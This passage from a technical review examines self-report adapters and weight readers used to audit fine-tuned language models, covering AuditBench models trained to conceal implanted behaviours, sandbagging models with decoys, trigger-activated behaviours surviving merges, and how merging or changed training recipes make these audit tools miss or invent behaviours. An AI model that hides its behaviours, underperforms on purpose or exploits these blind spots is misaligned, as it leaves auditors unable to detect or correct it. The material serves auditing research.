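An adapter trained this way therefore mainly detects changes, though it can also describe standing traits to some extent. How well it does this is uncertain. The models never reported the behaviours without an adapter, but the comparison doesn't show how often the adapter would report the same behaviours on a model that lacked them.

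This complicates the idea that an old adapter should be judged against a newly trained one. Suppose a developer's model picks up a bad habit in April, and an auditor has an adapter trained on the March version. The habit is a change from the model that adapter was trained on. If the auditor instead trains a new adapter on the June version, every copy of the model used in training has the habit, and none of the correct answers mention it. Judging by these two behaviours, the new adapter would report the habit less than half as often as the old one, provided the old one still worked in other respects. Replacing the adapter at every update could therefore hide the behaviours that persist longest.

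### Size, variety and very small adapters

Larger models gave better reports. With adapters trained on the same five categories, the share of correct reports on held-out organisms rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Training on more categories of behaviour helped most when the tested behaviours resembled those in training. On the 14-billion-parameter model, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports on held-out organisms from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Adding a category can also lower the rate. Among adapters for the 70-billion-parameter model trained only with the first stage, including the benign roles reduced the average rate on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%.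 Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour.

The number of organisms within a category mattered less. Using 40% of the organisms preserved all of the performance on AuditBench and most of it on held-out organisms. An auditor rebuilding an adapter for a successor model might therefore need only about 270 organisms instead of 682, although the experiment covered only the first training stage.

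Very small adapters also worked surprisingly well. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 LoRA in a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 LoRA in all layers. Shenoy and colleagues also replaced the adapter with one fixed vector, added at layer 20 for every input. This made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as they were without an adapter. The vector does not depend on the activations, so drift cannot change what it adds. If the same vector is added to two models, any difference between their reports must come from the models' own weights.

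### False reports, and an outside test

The adapter was especially likely to report behaviours from its training set when applied to the unmodified source model. Shenoy and colleagues don't give a rate for this case, so a user can't tell how much more often the adapter reports a behaviour when the model has one than when it doesn't.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the published adapter for Qwen3-14B on seven fine-tuned models with known behaviours and one control. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of its five answers described the target behaviour.

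The adapter's hit rate averaged 0.39 over all eight models. It was 1.00 for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies and for one that formatted its replies as a computer terminal session. It was 0.00 for a model that switched to French altogether, and close to zero for one that phrased everything as a request for cooperation. The two perfect scores may overstate how well the adapter generalises, because both behaviours fell in the training portion when Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default split of the original data. They could not confirm that the published adapter had used that split. How the audited model was fine-tuned also affected the results.

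Across the eight models, 59% of all answers named a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. For the two behaviours with almost no correct answers, the share was at least 99%. In these cases the adapter almost never described an ordinary assistant, so its completely wrong answers looked much like correct ones. Most of the wrong reports on the control model, which was trained on ordinary human-written answers, also described invented quirks.

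Kutsyk and Zieliński then trained a separate adapter for each of the eight models, using that model and its own fine-tuning data. The average hit rate rose to 0.66 and the share of invented behaviours fell to 29%. These adapters got some correct reports from every model, including those where the shared adapter had failed. If the new adapters were reading the models and not just repeating the data, the shared adapter's failures were not due to information missing from the models. To support the view that the adapters were reading the models, the researchers trained adapters on five checkpoints of the model that switched to French, using the same data each time. The hit rate was at most 0.08 at the two early checkpoints, where the model had learned little of the behaviour, and above 0.50 at the three later ones.

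An auditor could also try to filter out false reports with follow-up questions. Shenoy and colleagues trained a version of their adapter on yes-or-no questions as well, including whether the model had a particular behaviour, and it answered more than 90% of them correctly. If that accuracy holds on models unlike those in the training set, this would help an auditor who already suspects specific behaviours.

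### Does the adapter only make the model confess?

Another possible explanation for the adapter's success is that it makes admissions more likely without reading anything from the model. A language model can write in the voice of many characters, and further training gives it a default one, the helpful assistant. The adapter may push the model out of that role and into the role of someone who admits to strange habits. The content of the admissions would then come from whatever the model could already say about itself, or from invention.

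This explanation fits the fixed vector well, since pushing a model toward a role requires no information about that model. It also fits the invented quirks reported for models that have none. The AuditBench models had often given a description readily before they learned to withhold it, so a change of role might be enough to restore it.

Shenoy and colleagues propose something similar, an "introspection mode" that the adapter switches on. They examined one model organism, which added warnings about hazards and protective gear to its sentences, and translated its intermediate activations into words. Without an adapter, words related to the behaviour appeared in the middle layers and faded before the last. A rank-1 adapter at layer 20 made these words stronger, and they reached the output. Single-layer adapters also worked worse when placed after the middle of the model, as expected if later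 layers do much of the processing that produces the self-report.

But adopting a confessing role doesn't by itself give a model the right answer. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the adapter usually picked the correct topic out of thousands for models it had not been trained on, which guessing would almost never achieve. The sycophant's 16 biases are weaker evidence, because 100 answers about an assistant's faults could match a few of the 52 listed biases by luck, and Shenoy and colleagues don't report a count for a model without those biases.

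The evidence best fits a combined explanation in which the adapter makes the model more likely to describe an unusual behaviour, and traces of the fine-tuning in the model's activations determine which one. When those traces are weak or unfamiliar, the model describes a behaviour from the adapter's training instead. The effect of the benign roles supports this last part, since it shows that the mix of behaviours in the adapter's training changes what it reports on models outside that training.

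Either part could fail on its own after further training. If the model came to resist the push, an auditor would see ordinary assistant answers. If the push still worked but the traces had changed, the auditor would see confident descriptions of the wrong behaviour. Nearly all the failures that Kutsyk and Zieliński recorded on their two hardest models were of this second kind. An adapter that still produces fluent admissions on a new version may therefore no longer be reading that version's traces.

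### How close the targets come to a real update

The adapter for Llama 3.3 70B learned from fine-tunes of that model, and Shenoy and colleagues tested it on other fine-tunes of the same model. The test models differ widely in behaviour and in how they acquired it, but none is a new version of Llama produced by another full round of training by its developer. The sycophantic model's training most resembled a developer's procedure, with separate stages for documents, demonstrations and preference training, though all three served one artificial purpose. The tests also do not cover deliberate changes to a model's weights intended to defeat the adapter.

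Most of the targets are also LoRA fine-tunes. Each AuditBench model combines a rank-64 LoRA for the behaviour with a second LoRA that makes the model less likely to admit it. The cipher models are LoRA fine-tunes, and the sycophant is available as LoRA checkpoints from its three training stages. Shenoy and colleagues don't say which kind of training produced the two sandbagging models.

Updates that implant known behaviours may be unusually easy to interpret. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolated implanted behaviours in AuditBench models by keeping only the strongest direction of each weight-difference matrix. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than those researchers implant explicitly.

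Goel and colleagues applied adapters trained only on rank-1 LoRA models to models that had learned the same kind of hidden topic in other ways, including full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change. The table shows the average scores out of 5, next to the scores from twenty ordinary questions that included the secret code.

| Audited model and method | Rank-1 LoRA | Rank-64 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
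|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, adapter | 4.76 | 4.79 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, twenty questions with code | 4.73 | 4.66 | 4.53 |
| Gemma3-4B, adapter | 4.82 | 4.88 | 4.58 |
| Gemma3-4B, twenty questions with code | 4.62 | 4.72 | 4.68 |

The rank of the LoRA made almost no difference, but full fine-tuning lowered the Qwen adapter's score by two points and the Gemma adapter's by only a quarter of a point. Of the Qwen adapter's answers, 43% received the lowest score and 31% the highest. A weaker behaviour explains little of the Qwen loss, because twenty questions with the code still brought out the hidden topic nearly as easily, although a single question with the code revealed it less often than before. Raising the adapter's rank as far as 128 hardly helped. Each fully fine-tuned model had learned only one narrow behaviour, which is far from a developer's general update, and even so the results differed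 greatly between two similar small models.

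## Self-report adapters on publicly shared fine-tunes and changed training recipes

In all of those tests, researchers chose a behaviour and then trained a model to have it. Someone who fine-tunes a public model usually has a different goal, such as better medical answers, and if the model also becomes less safe, that is an unplanned side effect. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether self-report adapters can describe such side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Of these, 121 start from Qwen3-14B and 92 from Gemma3-12B-it, and all are LoRA adapters or similar add-ons.

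The collection is less varied than its size suggests. It includes a legal assistant and a model that talks like a pirate, but 17 of the 99 Qwen models in the training set are snapshots from one group's reinforcement-learning runs, and several others come from alignment research.

### Measuring side effects in public fine-tunes

The researchers put 1,523 harmful requests from four public benchmarks to each fine-tune and to its source model. A language model scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The requests fall into 13 categories, such as malware and fraud. If *e* is a model's average score in one category, the shift in that category is

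Δ*e* = *e*(fine-tune) − *e*(source model)

A shift of less than 0.08 in either direction counts as "largely unchanged". Shifts from 0.08 up to 0.60 count as "slightly" safer or riskier, and shifts of 0.60 or more count as "substantially" safer or riskier. The adapter has to give the right label when asked how the model's safety changed in that category.

Small differences in scores can change some of these labels. The elections and political persuasion category has only 20 requests, so if one answer scored two points higher, the average would rise by 0.1, enough to change the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier".

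Yoshida and colleagues trained on about four-fifths of the fine-tunes and nine of the categories. They kept all of an owner's models on the same side of the split, since one person's uploads often resemble each other. The split left 12 Qwen and 9 Gemma models for testing. One test used these held-out models with the nine training categories. Another used the training models with the four remaining categories, and the hardest used the held-out models with those four categories.

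The scores in the table are out of 100. Each is an average that combines accuracy with macro-F1, a measure that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The average covers both the five labels and a simpler choice between safer, unchanged and riskier. The delta-aware adapter is a new design by Yoshida and colleagues. The probe is a classifier, linear or with one hidden layer, that takes the fine-tuned model's activations on the same question as input.

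| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories | Same test, Qwen only | Same test, Gemma only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 | 46.6 | 36.0 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 | 39.2 | 34.4 |
| Always the commonest label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 | 32.9 | 34.5 |

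On new models in familiar categories, both adapters did much better than guessing. When the categories were also new, the standard adapter scored only 1.6 points above a method that ignores the model, and below the probe. The delta-aware adapter still beat the method that ignores the model by 7.6 points, but nearly all of that lead came from Qwen. On Gemma, it chose correctly between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier" 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always choosing the most common label.

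The hardest test is also small, with 48 combinations for Qwen (twelve models and four categories) and 36 for Gemma. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, which shows how much the result varies between training runs but not how much it depends on these particular models.

They concede that classification alone gives no clear reason to prefer an adapter to a probe. But a probe can't explain the change, so they also trained adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words. A language model compared each report with ten references, generated with a separate prompt from both models' actual answers. Reports written with an adapter scored well above those written without one in every test, and the delta-aware design scored highest overall. However, many fine-tunes within a category probably change in similar ways, so a report could earn some credit by describing the typical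 case. A typical report for each category, written without access to the model, would be a useful control.

Yoshida and colleagues trained these adapters on other public fine-tunes. Their results show how well the approach handles unplanned side effects, but not how well an adapter trained only on implanted behaviours would perform on the same models.

### Giving the adapter the fine-tuning change directly

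As the layer algebra showed, a standard adapter receives a layer's input but not the output of the fine-tuning update beside it. The delta-aware adapter receives that output. If *x* is the layer's input, *W*₀ the source model's matrix and *D* the fine-tuning update, the layer computes

*W*₀*x* + *B*[*A*₁ *N*(*W*₀*x*) ; *A*₂ *N*(*Dx*)]

*N* rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. *A*₁ reduces the original output to eight numbers, and *A*₂ reduces the fine-tuning change to another eight. The semicolon joins the two lists, and *B* turns the 16 numbers into a correction to the layer's output. The total rank is the same as in the standard adapter.

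This could help because the adapter no longer has to infer the update from its effects on later layers, and because the rescaling keeps large updates from overwhelming the adapter and small ones from going undetected. When Yoshida and colleagues copied only the update's outputs from one model into another, the delta-aware adapter's answer moved toward the second model's correct answer. The standard adapter's answer moved less, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

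The formula has no separate *Dx* term. An ordinary fine-tuned layer adds all of *Dx* to its output, but here the update can affect the output only through those eight numbers. The model that writes the report is therefore closer to the source model given a summary of the update than to the fine-tuned model describing itself. Adding the full *Dx* term made the results worse on average, though they varied a lot between seeds.

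The researchers tested several such variants on Qwen, with new models and new categories. The figures are macro-F1 over the five labels.

| Variant | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full design | 32.5 |
| With *Dx* also added in full | 26.6 |
| Without rescaling | 24.1 |
| Original output fed to both branches | 18.4 |
| Sum of both fed to both branches | 17.5 |
| Fine-tuning change fed to both branches | 17.4 |

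Neither input is enough alone, and adding them together before feeding them in loses most of the benefit. The full design's advantage is less consistent in familiar categories, where feeding in the sum gave a higher macro-F1 for direction (65.3 against 57.9).

The design requires the update to be separate from the base model's weights. A published LoRA file meets this requirement, but many developers merge the update into the weights permanently. An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning could recover *D* by subtraction, but each adapted layer would then need a second full matrix multiplication. All 213 fine-tunes were separate add-ons, so the experiments don't cover full fine-tuning.

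### The same behaviour with different training settings

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested reuse more directly, because they used the published adapter for Qwen3-14B unchanged. Their most puzzling result was that the adapter scored perfectly on the model that inserts French phrases but failed completely on the one that switches to French altogether. But the two models also differed in how they were made. The first was an original model from the adapter's developers, while Kutsyk and Zieliński had trained the second with a larger LoRA.

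They therefore trained both behaviours again with different settings. One recipe used the same settings as the adapter's own model organisms, with rank 16 in every layer and a scaling constant α of 32. The other used rank 64 and an α of 256, and skipped the last layers. Under the usual rule, LoRA multiplies its update by α divided by the rank, so the multiplier is 2 in the first recipe and 4 in the second. A third version added the last layers back to the second recipe. The table shows the share of 100 questions for which at least one of five answers described the behaviour.

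| Fine-tuning settings | Inserts French phrases | Switches to French |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16, α = 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Rank 64, α = 256, last layers left out | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rank 64, α = 256, all layers | 0.04 | 0.00 |

For the inserted phrases, changing the settings alone removed nearly all of the adapter's success, even though its training had probably included that behaviour. Restoring the missing layers didn't help, so they were not the cause. The behaviour was still readable, since adapters that Kutsyk and Zieliński trained separately for each version scored between 0.61 and 0.81.

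The switch to French caused a different kind of failure. Matching the settings raised the score only to 0.13, below the 0.27 the same model scored without an adapter, so the adapter made the model's reports worse.

Moving from the small training recipe to the large one didn't always lower the score. The score fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for a model that gives false answers, stayed about the same for one that puts poison in fish recipes, and rose from 0.00 to 0.33 for one that was trained to name former German cities and then brings up German nationalism unprompted. The last comparison is weak because the small recipe had produced a much milder version of the behaviour.

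Rank alone probably doesn't explain the lost French phrases. Goel and colleagues found almost no difference between rank 1 and rank 64, and newer experiments had similar results. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained adapters on Gemma 3 1B to name the language task a fine-tune had learned, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. An adapter trained on rank-1 models scored 3.95 out of 5 on new rank-1 models, 3.87 on rank-16 models and 3.89 on rank-64 models. The scale of the update is a more plausible cause, but Kutsyk and Zieliński changed rank and α together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of rank and scale.

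Boëlle and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. These changes did lower the adapter's scores. Their remedy is to train on averages of existing model organisms as well as on the originals. If two organisms have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the new one has weights

λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

with λ between 0 and 1, and the correct answer combines both descriptions. This produces many new weight changes without any further fine-tuning. As the number of training models grew, adapters trained this way lost less from the changed settings than ordinary ones did. Multiplying each update by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 helped only slightly, though the change of recipe in the French experiment may have been larger than that.

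On the AuditBench versions of Qwen3-14B, an ordinary adapter soon memorised its 520 training models and stopped improving. Averaging raised the share of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. The gain depended on how the audited model was trained to behave and to hide that behaviour. It was largest, at 7.3 points, for models trained on chats and then preference-trained against confessing. It was 0.36 points for models trained on documents with the same preference training, and on these models the ordinary adapter was barely better than no adapter. Averages can only recombine what the training set already has, and Boëlle and colleagues say that larger changes in procedure, such as a move from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, remain difficult. They also describe the adapter as tied to one source checkpoint.

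### Training an adapter for each audited model

The separate adapters that Kutsyk and Zieliński trained for each model give up on reuse. To train one, which they call a Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), they first run the audited model on its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, then take the average difference in activations as a direction that represents the learned behaviour. The adapter's training has three aims:

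- to continue general openings such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that", which never name the behaviour;
- to keep the activations close to the behaviour's direction while the model answers;
- to keep the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because otherwise it may perform it, for instance by answering in French.

Removing any one of the three ruined the reports. With all three, SAR gave more correct reports than the published adapter and about half as many false ones. The same settings worked on Gemma-4-12B-it, where four models averaged 0.62, close to the eight Qwen models' average of 0.66.

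In the experiment on five checkpoints of the French-switching model, Kutsyk and Zieliński also measured how well each checkpoint had learned the behaviour. They took a language detector's score for French with the trigger and subtracted its score without the trigger. The difference was at most 0.26 at the two early checkpoints, where the reports failed, and at least 0.70 at the three later ones, where the reports succeeded.

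That experiment doesn't test whether an adapter still works after the model is trained further, because each checkpoint had its own adapter. Attaching an adapter trained at step 120 to the model at step 160 would have tested this.

The language model that graded the answers gave too many positive verdicts. Four people and two other AI models checked a sample, and the grader gave about 25% more positive verdicts than the human majority. The table shows the share of individual answers that describe the true behaviour, corrected using all six raters' verdicts. These shares are not comparable with the scores above, which give credit if any of five answers is right.

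| Behaviour | SAR | Published adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to French | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Inserts French phrases | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Asks for cooperation | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Formats replies as a terminal session | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Gives harmful advice | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Brings up German nationalism | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Gives false answers | 0.73 | 0.16 |

The correction changed which adapter scored higher only for German nationalism, where the automatic grader had put the published adapter ahead. Each figure is based on about seven answers per verdict, so only the large gaps are informative. The raters' labels also reduced SAR's advantage in false reports, with the published adapter reporting nonexistent behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as SAR instead of twice as often.

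Like the published adapter, SAR often identifies the right behaviour but reports a made-up trigger. Its main limitation, though, is that it requires the fine-tuning data or something very similar. A developer auditing its own model has this data, but someone who downloads a model from a public site often doesn't. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers during training, so there may be no fixed set of examples from which to compute the behaviour's direction.

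### Reading the weight change itself

An auditor can also examine a fine-tuned model without running it. *LoRAcle*, the documentation for one such reader, describes a language model that takes the weight change as input and generates a description of what the fine-tune learned. The method uses singular value decomposition to split the weight change into directions ordered by strength, then inserts them into the reader's residual stream, much as an activation reader receives activations. Changes in the audited model's activations can't affect such a reader, but it still has to handle unfamiliar kinds of weight change.

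A self-report adapter can be trained without hand-designed behaviours. *LoRAcles* fine-tuned models on small sets of web documents and trained the adapter to answer questions about those documents. Performance rose steadily with the size of the training set, up to 100,000 LoRAs. In the published training data, each fine-tune covers between 1 and 22 documents, and the learning rate and number of passes vary at random, so the adapter is trained on a range of recipes from the start.

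Even so, these readers can be very sensitive to scale. According to the model card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, the first version scored 0% on AuditBench because the size of its inputs varied 32-fold between LoRAs of different rank, and it never learned to use those inputs. A scaling rule that kept the sizes similar raised the next version's peak score to 48.2%. A model counted as solved if any of six answers matched. This is consistent with Yoshida and colleagues' improvement from rescaling, and makes it more plausible that scale also caused the published adapter to fail on the French phrases.

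*LoRAcles* reports that the readers can describe some behaviours a model learned through full fine-tuning, where the change is not limited to a few directions. The readers are also prone to false reports and pick out only the most prominent changes, which the researchers say limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. They could easily miss a small but dangerous change in a developer's general update.

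## Merging models and interference between sets of weights

A developer can also make a successor by merging existing models, with no further training. "Merging" can mean a simpler operation too, in which the developer makes a LoRA adapter a permanent part of the model it belongs to. That operation should cause few problems for an old inspection adapter, but combining several models creates new ones.

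### Folding one adapter into its own base

Folding an adapter into the weights replaces *W* with *W* + *BA* and discards the separate adapter file. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the model's function unchanged because (*W* + *BA*)*x* equals *Wx* + *BAx*. Shenoy and colleagues folded each model organism's behaviour into the weights before attaching their introspection adapter, so that adapter was built for folded models.

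Rounding can still change the result of a merge. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 has no effect. The same 0.001 is kept if it is stored in a separate file, because bfloat16 values are much closer together near zero.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) required folded and unfolded models to give the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts. Most differences in the measured rates were small, but folding weakened the effect of one training method on both models tested, probably because rounding removed part of a small, spread-out update. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), folded checkpoints behaved like the adapter versions they came from. So when a probe does worse on a model with a folded-in LoRA, the fine-tuning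 is a more likely cause than the folding.

### Adding or averaging several fine-tunes

Combining several fine-tunes of one source checkpoint produces a model that nobody has trained. If their weight changes are Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the merged model has weights

*W*₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …

The λs set how much of each change the merge keeps. Plain averaging of *n* models sets each λ to 1/*n*. Task arithmetic, from 2022, multiplies the changes by a chosen factor and then adds them. TIES-Merging, from 2023, first removes the smallest changes, then picks the dominant sign for each weight and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE, from 2024, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest.

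In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) compared these methods on four public LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine.

| Method | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| No merge | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| All four added at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| Task arithmetic at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
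| TIES-Merging | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% |

Halving the changes restored the mathematics score almost completely. But none of the four adapters had improved that score by itself, so the result mainly shows that the merge kept Llama's original ability. A self-report adapter would have to describe what the four adapters had learned, and the score doesn't show whether the merge kept that.

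Some apparent interference came from using the wrong base model. In a controlled comparison, including an adapter made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 increased the loss on school mathematics from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Only 6 of 80 randomly chosen public adapters both declared the matching base model and had a weight change that was not close to zero. An auditor who receives a merge should check each parent for both conditions, since an inspection adapter is also made for one source checkpoint.

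### The cross-term between two weight changes

Interference can be defined for any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights. Let *f* be the log-probability that a model gives to one particular report about itself, and let *a* and *d* be two weight changes, each written as a long list of numbers. (In the earlier layer formulas, *d* was a change in activations.) Expanding *f* to second order around the source checkpoint gives

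*f*(*W*₀ + *a* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*W*₀) + (*g*ᵀ*a* + ½*a*ᵀ*Ha*) + (*g*ᵀ*d* + ½*d*ᵀ*Hd*) + *a*ᵀ*Hd*

Here *g* is the vector of first derivatives of *f*, and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives. The brackets are the effects of *a* alone and *d* alone. The remaining term, the cross-term *a*ᵀ*Hd*, is the parameter interference between the two changes, to this order of approximation.

The interaction can also be measured exactly, from four models:

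*f*(*W*₀ + *a* + *d*) − *f*(*W*₀ + *a*) − *f*(*W*₀ + *d*) + *f*(*W*₀)

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, show that this difference equals the average of *a*ᵀ*Hd* over the region of weights between the four models. The difference is at most the length of *a* times the length of *d* times the greatest curvature in that region. Halving both *a* and *d* therefore cuts this limit to a quarter, while the first-order effects *g*ᵀ*a* and *g*ᵀ*d* halve.

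Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* that after one step of gradient descent on the full dataset, the weight change is exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate. Adding the weight changes from several tasks is therefore the same as taking one training step on all the tasks together. Longer training introduces a second-order error. This helps explain why briefly fine-tuned models often merge well.

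Two weight changes can interfere even when they are at right angles. Suppose *f* is the product of two weights that both start at zero. Raising only one of them to 1 leaves *f* at zero, but raising both to 1 makes *f* equal 1. Weights in successive layers interact like this because the model multiplies by one and then by the other.

A self-report adapter needs a cross-term, an interaction between its effect and the fine-tune's, just as it needs drift in its inputs. Without one, the adapter would raise the log-probability of "I mention tidal pools" by the same amount on every model, whether or not the model had that habit. Training on model organisms builds a useful cross-term between the adapter and each organism's change. A merged model contains several changes at once, which may interfere with one another and with the adapter's reading of each.

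### What makes merged fine-tunes interfere

Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, separates three causes of damage. Let τ be one fine-tune's own change, λ the fraction of it that the merge keeps, and *s* the sum of the other changes as scaled in the merge. If *H* now describes the curvature of that fine-tune's loss, merging raises the loss by about half of

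*s*ᵀ*Hs* + 2(λ − 1)τᵀ*Hs* + (λ − 1)²τᵀ*H*τ

The *s*ᵀ*Hs* term is the loss from overlap, which occurs when the other fine-tunes have moved weights that this task is sensitive to. The middle term depends on signs, and for λ below 1 it adds to the loss when the other changes oppose τ. The last term is the loss from scaling down the fine-tune's own change.

When two fine-tunes are added at full strength, λ is 1 and the part that depends on sign disappears. A fully trained model is near a minimum of its own loss, so a change in either direction does about the same harm. Opposite signs matter more when the fine-tunes are averaged. If one fine-tune raises a weight by 0.03 and another lowers it by 0.02, the average change is 0.005, whereas TIES-Merging would keep the 0.03.

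In Moayedikia's small transformer experiment, the full formula correlated with the damage from merging, but no more strongly than the plain distance the weights had moved.

The evidence on overlap is also mixed. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) calls overlapping or conflicting updates a primary cause of interference between LoRA adapters. Ji and colleagues tested how much avoiding overlap helps, but they merged random weight changes that happened to improve a task rather than fine-tunes. Across five models, merging improved both tasks in 49.1% of cases when pairs were chosen for quality alone, and in 53.1% when the selection also favoured low overlap. They note that a study of fine-tuned image-text models found one kind of overlap to be a good sign for merging.

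A merge can fail without any interference. Ji and colleagues give an example in which one change gains a point on task A and loses two on task B, while another does the reverse. Adding them loses a point on both tasks, although the cross-term is zero. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) found something similar in language models by measuring the cross-term in the activations at every layer and subtracting it while the merged model ran. This restored none of the lost performance in merges that had collapsed, so the damage came from the separate changes.

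Scaling can also favour one fine-tune over the rest. In the merge by Aharon and colleagues, the mathematics adapter's weight change had a size of 16.6, while the other three were between 1.1 and 1.7. With equal λs, it would remain about ten times as large as the others, and an inspection adapter might report only the mathematics fine-tune.

### A prediction for three averaged fine-tunes

Suppose a developer averages three fine-tunes, each with a different habit, and an auditor attaches an adapter trained on full-strength changes. The cross-term between the adapter and the merge is

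*a*ᵀ*H*(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)/3

so the evidence for each habit is a third as strong as in training. The example below uses invented numbers to show what this could do to the reports.

Suppose the adapter gives every possible report a score, and each report's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. A full-strength habit gives its own report a score of 6, and an absent habit gives 0. "I have no unusual habits" always scores 3, as does one false report that the adapter often makes. Each true report scores 6/3 = 2 if the developer averages the three changes, and 6 if the developer adds them at full strength.

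| Audited model | Each true habit | "No unusual habits" | The common false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tune | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Average of three | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Sum of three | 32% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

In 100 answers from the averaged model, the auditor would see each real habit about 12 times and the false one about 32 times, so sorting reports by frequency would rank the false one above all three real ones. The summed model looks much better, but only because the example leaves out interference between the fine-tunes, which would be greater at full strength.

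No experiment has confirmed this prediction. Some existing results make the adapter seem more likely to name the wrong behaviour than to report nothing. As the λs shrink, the merged model approaches the source checkpoint, on which Shenoy and colleagues' adapter often reported habits from its training set. Their adapter also learned to describe only one behaviour per model, and it missed most of the reward-model sycophant's biases. On one of the two sandbagging models, which also had decoy behaviours, it often reported the decoys alongside or instead of the underperformance.

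The adapter might also be right to report nothing, because a habit may no longer appear in the model's behaviour once its weight change is scaled to a third. When Boëlle and colleagues scaled fine-tunes by random factors, they went no lower than 0.7 so that the behaviour would survive. But under Moayedikia's formula, a merge that keeps a third of a fine-tune's change keeps 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9, of its improvement in loss, if the other changes do no harm. The habit could then weaken less than the adapter's evidence for it, and the adapter could miss a habit that users still encounter.

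### Activations in a merged model

Averaging may disrupt activation readers and probes less than self-report adapters, because many readers and probes look for information that the source checkpoint already had. If three weight changes have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average is 0.58 times as long as each one, while their sum is 1.73 times as long. An averaged model may therefore be closer to the source checkpoint than any of its parents are, and its activations may have drifted less.

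Zhu found that activations in merges of Qwen2.5-1.5B were close to linear combinations of the activations in the models being merged, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.98. If they were exact averages, a linear probe's score on the merge would be the average of its scores on those models. But the part of the activation that the linear combination didn't account for still had a norm 1.5% to 14% of the full activation's, and the interaction at the model's output grew 111-fold between merges of two and six tasks. A probe or adapter that works on merges of two models may therefore not work on larger merges.

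In *RECALL* (2025), models fine-tuned on different tasks had similar activations in early layers and increasingly different ones in later layers. *CrossMean* (2026) points out that each layer of a merged model takes its input from the merged layers before it, so measurements on the parent models don't describe that layer's inputs. For the same reason, an auditor can't assume that a reader validated on every parent will work on the merged model.

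Merging can also change which behaviours a model has. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging LoRA adapters can bring back reasoning text in a model's output, and attributes this to conflicts in the final layers. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which hidden behaviours activated by a trigger survived merging or appeared only after harmless-looking models were combined. An audit of the parent models therefore cannot replace an audit of the merged model.

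Some systems merge adapters separately for each prompt. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) gives the most weight to adapters that seem relevant to the input and almost none to the rest, and concludes that destructive interference is not a dominant effect in this design. However, self-reports could still miss a habit, because a general question from an auditor, such as "Do you have any unusual habits?", might not select the adapter that contains it. The merged weights used to answer the question would then not include the habit.

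### The missing test on merged models

Nobody appears to have published a test of an existing inspection adapter, activation reader or probe on a model merged from several fine-tunes. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) trained new probes on merged Qwen2.5 models to measure what linguistic information they contained. Those results help judge whether information survives a merge, but they don't show whether a probe trained before the merge can still read it.

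For self-report adapters, the closest work is by Boëlle and colleagues, on averaged model organisms. For AuditBench, they averaged pairs of models at equal strength, pairing only models from the same category of behaviour, which gave 16,778 extra training answers. When training on a merge, they added a hint to the question saying that the model had a mixture of two behaviours.

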